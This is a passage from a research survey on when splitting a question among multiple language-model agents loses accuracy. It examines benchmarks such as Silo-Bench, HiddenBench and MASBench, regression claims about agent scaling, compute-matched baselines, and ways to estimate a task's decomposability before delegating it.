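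Guessing the masked character was the only task where splitting the script lowered scores at every chunk size. The clues are spread throughout the script, in how other people talk to and about the character. Llama scored 4 with 1,000-token chunks and 17 with 64,000-token chunks, nearly its score on the whole script. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference, so the missing clues probably weren't only at the boundaries. But even with the whole script, the models named fewer than one character in five, so their scores couldn't fall far when it was split.

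None of these experiments measured task loss directly. That would require the best possible reports and the best possible aggregator, which nobody has. The paper instead used a proxy based on how far the split system's results differed from the single model's. A task therefore counts as having high task loss because splitting it went badly, so the label can't also predict that outcome. (Trying a few documents at each chunk size is often enough to choose a good size, but that too means running the split.)

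### Silo-Bench

*Silo-Bench* comes closer to a real test because it grades tasks before any model attempts them. It divides 30 tasks into three levels by how many messages N agents need to exchange. In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number, every agent can send one result to a collector. In neighbour tasks, such as computing running totals, each agent mainly needs information from the agents next to it. In all-to-all tasks, such as sorting a list spread across the group, any agent may need data from any other.

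The researchers tested three open-weight models in groups of 2 to 100 agents that communicated by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. They ran 1,620 experiments across 54 configurations. Nobody assigned roles, so the agents had to decide who would collect what. The table shows the average percentage of agents that submitted the right answer.

| Level | Messages needed | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
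|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | about N | 62.0 | 27.4 | 20.7 |
| Neighbours | about N | 35.1 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| All-to-all | N log N to N² | 11.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Scores fall as the level rises, which seems consistent with the measure, but the number of messages can't account for much of the pattern. The first two levels need the same order of communication, yet for all three models the drop between them is larger than the drop to the third. Depth doesn't fit the individual tasks well, though it might explain the drop between levels, since the best method for neighbour tasks is a chain of N − 1 exchanges, while a collector can receive everything at once. DeepSeek got 69% on running totals, where every total depends on all the earlier agents, and 0% on moving averages, where agents need only a few values from their neighbours.

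The differences within a level are even larger. These are DeepSeek's scores on five aggregation tasks, averaged over group sizes and ways of communicating:

| Task | What each agent can send | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Does any agent hold a given pattern? | Yes or no | 99.6% |
| Largest number | One number | 93.3% |
| Number of distinct items | Its list of items | 47.5% |
| Standard deviation | Three numbers | 16.7% |
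| Checksum (exclusive-or of all numbers) | One number | 6.1% |

The largest number and the checksum need messages of the same size, but their scores are 87 points apart. One likely reason is that missing some of the numbers is more likely to make the checksum wrong. An agent that has seen half the group's numbers has about a 50% chance of having seen the largest, but almost no chance of getting the checksum right, since any single number can change it. Prover-estimator debate requires stability for a similar reason. The exclusive-or used in the checksum is also awkward for a language model to compute, and the scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

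Another reason counting distinct items is at the wrong level in Silo-Bench is that the levels ignore message length. Two lists overlap exactly when together they contain fewer distinct items than the sum of their lengths, so this task is at least as hard as set disjointness and can require sending nearly the entire lists. Silo-Bench counts this as one message per agent.

For GPT-OSS, the paper also reports how a single agent performed when given all the data. Each agent in a group holds the same amount of data regardless of the group's size, so the single agent's input grows with the size of the group it replaces.

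| Group size | Aggregation: one agent / group | Neighbours: one agent / group | All-to-all: one agent / group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 / 82.0 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 80.0 / 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 / 51.3 | 73.3 / 22.0 | 60.0 / 9.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 5.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 |

With two agents, the decomposition loss is 15, 28 and 39 points for the three levels, which is the expected order. With ten, it is 25 points for aggregation and 51 for each of the other two levels. With 100, it is about 10 points at every level, because the single agent fails too. The exact losses are uncertain. Two-agent scores average 62% in this comparison, but the paper's overall results give GPT-OSS 34% with two agents, which would make the loss much larger.

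### Did the agents lack information or fail to combine it?

On aggregation tasks, DeepSeek had a partial-correctness score of 88% but a success rate of 62%. *Silo-Bench* interprets the 26-point gap as a failure to combine information that the agents had already received. Some failures clearly were of this kind. In one run, an agent had all the agents' data but counted 619 numbers in a range that contained 620. In the three-part identity, such a failure would be aggregator loss.

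The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the partial score for these tasks counts every agent whose answer is within a tolerance of the right one. Such an agent may have added up complete data badly, or it may never have received a small part of the data. The researchers reviewed the logs of about 300 runs and found that the most common failure was submitting too early, which happened in 37% of runs. One agent answered after hearing from 28 of 100 agents. In 30% of runs the agents submitted conflicting answers, and in 29% at least one agent had all the data and still got the answer wrong. A run could have several of these problems.

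The agents organised themselves sensibly in some respects. When looking for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent without being told to. But an agent that collects results can be overwhelmed. On all-to-all tasks, groups in which a leader emerged never succeeded, while those without one succeeded a third of the time. Adding a round of planning before the exchange raised DeepSeek's score on these tasks from 11.5% to 17.8%, so poor organisation caused a small part of the loss.

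### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied a related failure in people since the 1980s. Suppose three colleagues are choosing between two candidates. All three know candidate B's three strengths. Candidate A has four strengths, one known to all three colleagues and each of the others known to a different colleague. Each colleague sees two strengths for A and three for B, although A is better overall. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) proposed that groups often fail to uncover hidden profiles because their discussions sample information in a biased way. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling discussions between AI agents, a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew.

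Very little communication would be enough here, since each colleague only has to mention one strength. But none of them knows which of their facts the others lack.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of language models. In one task, four community leaders must evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one further fact:

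- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because its driveway is still open. This is an example of synergy, because a high river and a planned release of water are each much less informative alone.

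Across 15 models, agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time on average, while groups with the facts divided among them did so only 30.1% of the time after discussion. The decomposition loss is about 51 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest loss, at 31 points, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest, at 75. A model's ability to solve the tasks alone didn't reliably predict how well a group of its copies would do.

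Splitting the facts among a group reduced accuracy less for people than for GPT-4.1. On three of the tasks, human groups of four were right 38.5% of the time after a 15-minute chat, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% with the facts split and 73.3% with all of them.

We can't use these losses to predict losses on ordinary questions, because the researchers built the benchmark from questions with strong dependence. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, with instructions that removing any one hidden fact should leave the answer undetermined. The researchers then kept only tasks that agents nearly always got wrong before discussion and nearly always got right with all the facts. We therefore can't tell from this benchmark whether losses are smaller when dependence is weaker.

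It does show how much the loss can change when the dependence stays the same. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues varied how the agents communicated:

| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and doubts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts posted at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

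In the third row, each agent shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents still didn't know that their information differed. GPT-4.1's accuracy differs by 89 points between the first and last rows, even though the questions and the division of facts are the same. No measure based only on how the facts depend on one another could predict both results.

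More discussion didn't help much. In the three-task version, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% with 5 rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20. Larger groups tended to do worse. Groups of three were right 51% of the time and groups of seven 2%, although the tasks differed by group size and most sizes had only a handful of tasks.

The instructions may have contributed to the failure. They told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that the other agents had different facts. Telling GPT-4.1 to share everything raised its accuracy on the three tasks to 46.7%, still well below 73.3%.

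### Reconciling the two benchmarks

HiddenBench and Silo-Bench seem to disagree about why agents fail. In HiddenBench, agents can combine the facts almost perfectly once someone states them, so they fail because they don't state them. Silo-Bench attributes the failure to how agents combine the information they have shared.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* helps reconcile these findings by separating failures to select the right evidence from failures to use it. A HiddenBench task like the evacuation has about a dozen short facts, which are easy to combine, but selecting the right ones is hard because an agent can't tell its private fact from the shared ones. In Silo-Bench, all agents are told that no one can solve the task alone, so the need to exchange data is obvious. The hard part is collecting contributions from up to 100 agents and calculating with them. Agents therefore fail mostly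 at the step that each benchmark makes hard.

Selection gets harder as the number of necessary facts grows, because a group can pass on most of its evidence and still almost never pass on all of it. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the agents had to make ten disclosures between them for the group to gain from its separate evidence. They made all ten in only 6% of cases. If the disclosures had been independent, all ten would have been made in 0.9% of cases, which corresponds to an average chance of about 62% for each disclosure.

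### Question answering with divided evidence

Both benchmarks use artificial tasks. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted questions from HotpotQA, which are meant to require two paragraphs, though many can be answered by shortcuts. It divided the evidence between two agents, which had up to ten turns to share what they knew. They either talked freely or marked each message as a question, a response or a final answer.

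| Model | Free conversation (F1) | Marked messages (F1) | Change in message tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 | 33.5 | −58% |
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 | 49.7 | −73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.9 | 55.5 | −45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 | −71% |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 | 59.2 | −58% |

Marked messages were shorter and led to better answers for all five models, so the length of an exchange is a poor measure of how much useful evidence it contains. In one example, the agents had to decide which of two authors had won more often across two prizes. The first agent's documents listed three wins for one author and none for the other. In free conversation, it took this to mean that the second author had won nothing, and answered before its partner had spoken. With marked messages, it asked whether there were other wins, and its partner listed four. The instructions for marked messages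 required the first message to be a question, which directly prevented this mistake.

The researchers tried to remove shortcuts by checking that the supporting sentences were enough to answer each question and that the remaining text was not. But these checks keep or remove all the supporting sentences at once, so they don't test whether one agent's share would be enough, which determines whether the agents need each other. The edge test in MuSiQue comes closer to testing this.

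We also can't calculate the decomposition loss from the scores, because MASBench doesn't report how one agent would score with all the evidence. The agents lost some points for reasons unrelated to the split. In a sample of 40 low-scoring conversations, 16 ended in incomplete answers and 11 in answers that broke the required format.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) includes a comparison with a single reader on HotpotQA. Two agents each held one of the supporting documents without knowing the question, and a third had the question and some irrelevant documents. In one configuration, the third agent's answer exactly matched the correct one 23.8% of the time when the others forwarded their documents as text, and 35.9% of the time when it received all the raw documents directly. Any measure of information or dependence would predict no loss, because the senders forwarded their documents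 complete, but the loss was 12 points. The way the documents reached the reader must have mattered, so if a comparison changes both how the evidence is divided and how it is presented, researchers can mistake one effect for the other.

*TeamGym* (2026) has a design that could separate some of these effects. It uses problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering, and has three conditions. In the first, one agent receives all the relevant information. In the second, a group receives the same information divided among its members. In the third, the same group receives longer source documents, and each member must first extract their piece of the information. Comparing the first two conditions gives the loss from dividing the information, and comparing the last two gives the further loss from having to find it.

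## Statistical models of when several agents beat one

One benchmark can show whether a particular task splits well. To predict how a new task will behave, researchers have to compare many tasks and find what those that split well have in common. Kim, Gu and colleagues attempted this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a preprint from December 2025. They later added more data and published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

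### Six benchmarks, five arrangements

The larger sample has 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the benchmarks) and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
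- Centralized: an orchestrator gives subtasks to three agents and reviews their results.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the best and worst changes reported for teams, relative to that rate.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
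|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In percentage points, centralized teams gained 28 on Finance-Agent, and independent teams lost 40 on PlanCraft.

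Kim and colleagues gave all configurations the same prompts and tools, and describe the computing budgets as matched, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Other figures in the paper suggest that the teams used more tokens. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task, while a centralized team's three agents could take 45 between them. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per token as centralized teams, although the two succeeded about equally often overall. If the teams did use more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing and their gains on Finance-Agent less so.

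### Explaining the extremes

On a Finance-Agent question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company filings, and covered neither in much depth. A centralized team assigned the news, the filings and the effects on operations to different agents, and its orchestrator combined their findings.

On PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the diorite and crafting. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed.

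Kim and colleagues conclude that PlanCraft's steps depend on one another too strictly for teams of agents to help. This example supports a weaker conclusion, that the team chose a pointless split. Very little information had to pass between the steps, and MAKER's million moves show that a long chain can split well when each handover is small. Kim and colleagues also suggest that messages used up tokens the agents needed for the task, but that would happen with any split whose benefits were smaller than its overhead.

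Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, based on how strictly the steps must follow one another, how much the environment changes, and how badly teams did compared with single agents. The score therefore includes the outcome that a measure of decomposability should predict, and they calibrated the final scores against the teams' results as well. Even so, Finance-Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost the most, scores 0.419. The paper puts the boundary between gains and losses at about 0.40, which would place Finance-Agent among the losses. SWE-bench Verified scores 0.255, well below that boundary, yet all four kinds of team did worse than single agents there on average.

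The paper attributes the difference to decomposability, since parts of a financial analysis can proceed separately but crafting steps can't. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured decomposability independently of the results.

### What the regression measures

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate. In a blog post also called *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) describe decomposability as one of the task properties the regression uses. However, no variable in the published equation measures decomposability. The only task properties in the equation are the number of tools and the single-agent baseline.

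The equation also includes five measures of coordination, such as the number of messages per turn. These can't stand in for decomposability, because each measure has a single value per arrangement, used for all six benchmarks. A centralized team, for example, has the same overhead on PlanCraft as on Finance-Agent. In the regression, these two benchmarks differ only in their number of tools (four and five) and their single-agent scores.

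R² is the share of the variation in success rates that a model explains. Cross-validation calculates it on configurations left out of the fitting.

| Predictors | Parameters | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability, number of tools, number of agents | 4 | 0.360 |
| Adding the coordination measures | 10 | 0.363 |
| Adding the single-agent baseline | 11 | 0.358 |
| Adding interactions between predictors | 20 | 0.373 |

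The last 16 parameters raise R² by only 0.013, while the full model's R² has a standard deviation of 0.17 across the parts of the data used for testing. AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, is worst for the full model. Even a high R² wouldn't mean the regression predicts decomposition loss, since much of the variation in success rates comes from some AI models being better than others.

The fit was better in the first preprint, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and had an R² of 0.513. After Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks, R² fell to 0.373, and the estimated penalty for coordinating agents on tasks with many tools shrank from 0.330 to 0.096. Part of the original pattern was probably specific to the first four benchmarks. R² rises to 0.413 if the capability score is each model's average single-agent result on the six benchmarks, but computing that score requires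 running all six.

### The 45% threshold

The published version calls the single-agent baseline the "most robust predictor" of whether teams help. It reports that adding agents is unlikely to improve the result if a single agent already scores above about 45%.

The threshold comes from two coefficients. If B is how many standard deviations a baseline is above the average, the estimated effect of more agents is

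0.040 − 0.236 × B.

This is zero at B = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. But the first coefficient is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The evidence that the threshold is robust is also less direct than it sounds. Configurations on the same benchmark aren't independent, so Kim and colleagues repeated the significance tests with the six benchmarks as clusters. The single-agent baseline remained significant (p = 0.004), but its coefficient only shows that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. The term for whether adding agents helps less as the baseline rises lost significance (p = 0.105). A related term, which remained significant (p = 0.030), indicates that a high baseline hurts most in arrangements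 that let errors spread, and this partly supports the threshold.

Some of the pattern arises because a success rate can't exceed 100%. In relative terms, a rate of 34.9% can rise by at most 187%, and one of 56.8% by at most 76%. Chance also contributes, because the team's gain looks larger when the single agent happens to score low on the test questions.

Still, the threshold puts Finance-Agent and PlanCraft on the correct sides, which the complexity score doesn't. The threshold predicts the direction of the change better than its size. WorkBench has the highest baseline, but its results barely changed, while PlanCraft's fell sharply.

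### What the 87% and 94% figures test

Kim and colleagues got the 87% figure by fitting the regression to some configurations and using it to choose the best arrangement for others. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a model based on capability alone was right 54% of the time. The held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest, so the regression could use one model's results on PlanCraft to predict another model's. Kim and Liu's post refers to "unseen tasks", but the published abstract more accurately describes this as selection within a domain.

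The 94% figure comes closer to a test on new tasks. The first preprint used four benchmarks to put the threshold near 45%. On the two benchmarks added later, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, that threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It didn't predict which kind of team to use. Each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks, so its score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Always predicting that teams won't help might also have done well, at least on SWE-bench Verified.

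Kim and colleagues also tested the regression on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three, at 56% success. Hybrid teams got between 39% and 44%, and other teams did better each time. The single-agent baseline was a better guide to how much a team would help. The best team improved on a single agent by 7% for GPT-5.2, which had a baseline of 45%, and by about 40% for the two Gemini models, whose baselines were 36% and 34%.

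An overseer can use the threshold only if someone has measured a single agent's performance on similar questions with known answers. For questions that no agent can answer alone, the single-agent baseline is zero, so the rule always favours a team, however much the parts depend on one another.

### Depth and width

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about sequential tasks. In *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, they find that the benefit of debate between agents grows with a task's depth and width. Width here means the number of skills, such as addition and multiplication, that each step needs, not the number of subquestions that can be worked on at once.

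Suppose a step needs w skills and an agent applies each correctly with probability q. The agent then gets the step right with probability s = q^w, and all d steps right with probability s^d. In a team, N agents attempt each step, and if at least one is right, the aggregator picks the right answer with probability r. The team's chance of success is

[r(1 − (1 − s)^N)]^d.

With q = 90% and two skills per step, s is 81%. Three agents and an aggregator with r = 95% get a step right 94% of the time. The team raises the chance of success from 66% to 89% over two steps, and from 12% to 56% over ten. The relative gain grows without limit as steps are added, but this can be misleading because both chances of success shrink toward zero. Over 100 steps, the team succeeds 0.3% of the time and the single agent less than once in a billion attempts.

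The proof covers only cases where the team does better than the single agent at each step. If r is 75%, the team gets a step right 74% of the time, and over ten steps it succeeds 5% of the time, compared with 12% for the single agent. Depth therefore magnifies any existing advantage or disadvantage, so the formula is compatible with teams failing on PlanCraft.

Tang and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen-2.5-32B on 900 mathematics problems and 2,500 writing tasks. The benefit of using several agents grew with both dimensions, but more with depth. In the writing tasks, a text had to include every keyword from a list. Teams and single agents wrote about equally well, but single agents left out keywords more often.

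The two studies mostly measure different things. In Tang and colleagues' debates, every agent works on the whole question, so the benefit comes from extra attempts and criticism rather than from splitting the question. Tang and colleagues also compared several agents with one written-out attempt, without equalising computation. These differences don't fully resolve the conflict, because Kim and colleagues' decentralized teams also debated, and did 41.5% worse than single agents on PlanCraft. Tang and colleagues list how much subtasks depend on or conflict with one another as a further dimension that they haven't studied.

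Depth can also favour real splitting because it fills up a single agent's context, which Tang and colleagues' formula leaves out. In the model from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, if errors grow steadily with context length, a chain with a fresh agent for each step wins once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk),

where h is the loss per handover, λ the extra loss per token of context, s the length of the summary passed on and k the number of tokens each step adds. (Here s is a length, not a probability.) With h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400, the chain wins from 22 steps. If a longer context causes no extra errors, it never wins.

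The paper tested a version of this on reconciling a ledger, with a new agent taking over every five transactions. It measured separately how much long contexts and handovers each hurt performance, and predicted that splitting the work would start to beat using a single agent at 10 transactions. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. No test was near 10 transactions, so the exact crossover point is unconfirmed.

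### How unequal computation inflates gains

A team of agents that makes 15 calls to a model should at least beat a single call, but a harder test is whether it beats a vote over 15 separate attempts. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies, covering 516 team configurations, with this harder test in mind.

One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, illustrates the problem. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 percentage points. But a simple vote over five separate attempts was right 74.7% of the time. The debate began with those same five attempts, so its further rounds used more computation and lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

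In the five studies that reported both comparisons, teams beat a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they did not beat repeated attempts. Only 15 of those 53 gains over a single attempt were clearly larger than chance. In each of the eight studies with a repeated-attempt or budget-matched baseline, teams scored lower than the baseline on average, by 4.2 points overall. In the ninth study, which compared systems at roughly similar cost, teams scored 2 points higher.

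Equal numbers of agents and attempts don't make a comparison fair, because debaters also have to read one another's messages. For K agents and T rounds, the equivalent number of single attempts is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is now the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. If the prompt and answer are equally long, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 35 single attempts.

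Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that the amounts of computation don't always have to be exactly equal. If a single-agent method does at least as well as a team while using no more computation, the team has no advantage over the best single-agent method at that amount of computation. To show that a team does better than a particular method, researchers have to give that method at least as much computation as the team.

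The audit's sample isn't representative. Six of the nine studies were sceptical reassessments, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Only 18 comparisons came from Kim and colleagues, all on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the audit leaves out their large gains on Finance-Agent. Many of the other agent teams debated questions that every member could see in full. The results are therefore stronger evidence against debate as a substitute for repeated attempts than against splitting a long task.

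### When the evidence is split

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran an experiment with both shared and split evidence, using Llama 3.1 8B. On 250 exam questions that all agents could see, debate scored 56.7%, and a vote over 16 attempts scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer at the end of 16.4% of debates, compared with 2.4% of the time for five separate attempts, so agreement is again weak evidence that an answer is right.

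The split-evidence test was a hidden-profile task with four candidates. All five agents knew four criteria that favoured a decoy. Six other criteria favoured the right candidate, but each agent knew only two of them.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote of five agents with split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
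| Vote over 30 attempts with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate in which messages come from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | – |

Extra votes lowered accuracy because most voters preferred the decoy. Debate did better than voting, but the other rows make it doubtful that this was because the agents pooled evidence. Agents did better still when the messages were about other questions, and random guessing beat every method that split the evidence. When all five agents named the decoy, an agent abandoned it only 4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. Debate's advantage over voting may therefore have come partly from disrupting the agents' first answers.

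Debate scored 74 percentage points lower than one agent that had all the evidence, and used 30 times as many tokens. The model was small and the task artificial, so the size of this gap may not apply to current models. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1 14B got all 50 questions right with the full evidence and none when the evidence was split.

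## Estimating decomposability before the question is delegated

An overseer who needs to measure a question's decomposability before delegating it may have to do so very early. In a study of 743,819 tool calls by AI agents in real use, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) found that agents tended to delegate at the start, and were no more likely to delegate as their context filled up.

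### Having a model draw the dependency graph

Most questions don't come with a dependency graph, but a language model can list the subquestions and identify which ones depend on the answers to others. Standard software can then compute the resulting graph's depth or estimate its treewidth.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, from February 2026, tested how well a model can list the subquestions. Qwen2.5-72B split multi-step factual questions from six datasets, and the researchers compared the results with reference decompositions they had checked by hand. They inspected 120 of the model's decompositions and judged 103 (85.8%) valid, meaning they fitted the question and kept its intended steps. In an automatic comparison, 84.1% of the model's steps matched a reference step, and the model covered 86.9% of the reference steps.

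These figures cover only steps, and a model can list every step correctly but miss a dependency between two of them. Some planning benchmarks therefore score steps and dependencies separately, including those in *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (2026). Dependencies seem to be harder to get right. *OrchBench* (2026) found that model-written graphs usually covered a task's content well, but that larger graphs had more overlapping subtasks and worse dependencies. Its check is also lenient, because it tests only whether the dependencies are plausible.

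Models do much better when a question's structure is explicit. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 perfectly recovered the three steps of arithmetic problems of the form (a + b) × (c + d), where the brackets mark the parts. Ordinary language has fewer such cues. One quiz question mentions that the film *We're No Angels* is about three escaped convicts, names the actors who played two of them and asks who played the third. Splitting it by sentence produces one piece that isn't a question and another that doesn't identify the film. *AgentWeave* (2026), a system for running AI agents efficiently, keeps a question whole if it can't establish that a split is safe. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't help with questions too large for anyone to answer whole.

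### What a missed link does

Suppose 20 contracts form a ring, each sharing a term with the next and the last with the first. If a model finds each of the 20 links with probability 87%, independently of the others, it finds all of them only 6% of the time. (The 87% is borrowed from the figure for steps, since the audit has none for links.)

How much a missed link distorts the estimate depends on the measure:

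- Treewidth falls by at most one per missed link, because adding one end of the link to every bag repairs the tree decomposition. For the ring, it falls from 2 to 1.
- Depth can fall much further. If 20 subquestions form a chain of 19 arrows and the model misses the middle one, the longest path has only 9.
- A bridge is a link whose removal cuts the graph in two. The ring has no bridges, but if the model misses one link, all 19 that remain look like bridges.

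The last case matters because *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends handing work to another agent only at bridges. The overseer would wrongly see 19 safe places to cut the graph, which has none.

A missing link in the graph can harm the split more than the estimate. If the graph lacks the link between contracts 20 and 1, no answerer has to see both, so nobody may notice that the plan breaks a term the two contracts share. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a similar failure in software, where a step that analyses several files starts before another step has finished reading one of them. The system can catch this during the run because the input is visibly incomplete, but someone reading contract 4 sees no such sign that contract 15 matters.

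An extra link makes a question look harder than it is and may waste work, but it doesn't hide anything. Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this asymmetry. On a benchmark of everyday tasks, they compared the bridges their system predicted with those annotators had marked. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system's F1 score was 0.66. F1 combines the share of predicted bridges that were real with the share of real bridges found. Task scores, adjusted for tokens used, depended more on avoiding false bridges than on finding every real one.

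Their experiments also provide some evidence that a graph drawn early can be useful. On the same benchmark, a single agent scored 53.6, a team whose graph was fixed beforehand scored 68.9, and a team that updated its graph during the work scored 71.8. On two coding benchmarks, splitting brought no clear benefit. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to coding tasks having few bridges, but they inferred that from the completed work.

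### Choosing a method for each question

A model can also choose how to answer a question without drawing a graph first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini in *Select-Then-Decompose*.

1. The model considers whether the question has clear logical steps, may need several attempts, or calls for gathering varied information.
2. It chooses one of six methods. Three use a single call to the model: answering directly, using chain of thought, and writing a plan and following it. The other three use several calls: alternating between reasoning and subtasks, working through a list of subtasks, and working through a graph of subtasks.
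3. After answering, the model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1.
4. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, starting with a direct answer and moving towards the more expensive ones.

The table gives scores out of 100, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. The "best fixed method" is whichever of the six scored highest on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Best fixed method | Select-Then-Decompose |
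|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.2 (396) | 93.2 (396) | 93.6 (517) |
| Competition mathematics | 50.7 (890) | 52.1 (10,521) | 52.4 (2,560) |
| Programming | 86.3 (725) | 90.1 (3,422) | 88.6 (846) |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 (1,467) | 65.5 (6,600) | 65.3 (1,640) |
| Story containing 5 trivia answers | 49.8 (591) | 64.6 (3,432) | 59.2 (2,903) |
| Story containing 10 trivia answers | 51.2 (816) | 64.1 (6,596) | 55.7 (1,462) |

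On the first four benchmarks, the system came close to the best fixed method or slightly beat it, usually with far fewer tokens. It did worst on the stories, where splitting helped most. On stories with ten trivia questions, a graph of subtasks scored 12.9 points higher than chain of thought, but the system gained only 4.5 of those points. This is a poor sign for prediction, because the trivia questions are independent and should be easy to recognise as separable. Across all the benchmarks, about 85% of the system's final choices were single-call methods.

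Much of the benefit may also come from checking the answer afterwards, which isn't prediction. Without the confidence check, the system scored 86.0% on programming, about the same as using chain of thought every time. (The comparison is rough, because the percentages fit 164 problems for this version and 131 for the others.)

Liu and colleagues wrote the selection instructions after seeing which methods did well on these benchmarks, and they set the 0.7 threshold using the story task. On a reading benchmark they hadn't used before, the system scored 74.3%, compared with 72.4% for chain of thought and 75.3% for a list of subtasks. In the methods with separate subtasks, the model saw the whole original question at each step, so these experiments don't test answerers who see only part of the question.

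### Routers tested on new questions

A router is software that sends each question to the system most likely to answer it well. *HM-ROUTER* (2026) chooses among 293 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. The researchers trained it on 70% of the questions from 12 benchmarks, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with five different splits. When accuracy was measured relative to a perfect choice of combination, it scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the best competing router that also learned from results.

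This is good evidence that the text of a question helps predict which system will do well on it. But the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, and the router doesn't decide whether to split a question.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe a router that does make this decision. It gives each question a complexity score from 0 to 10:

score = 0.15 × length + 0.25 × requirements + 0.20 × domains + 0.20 × tools + 0.20 × reasoning.

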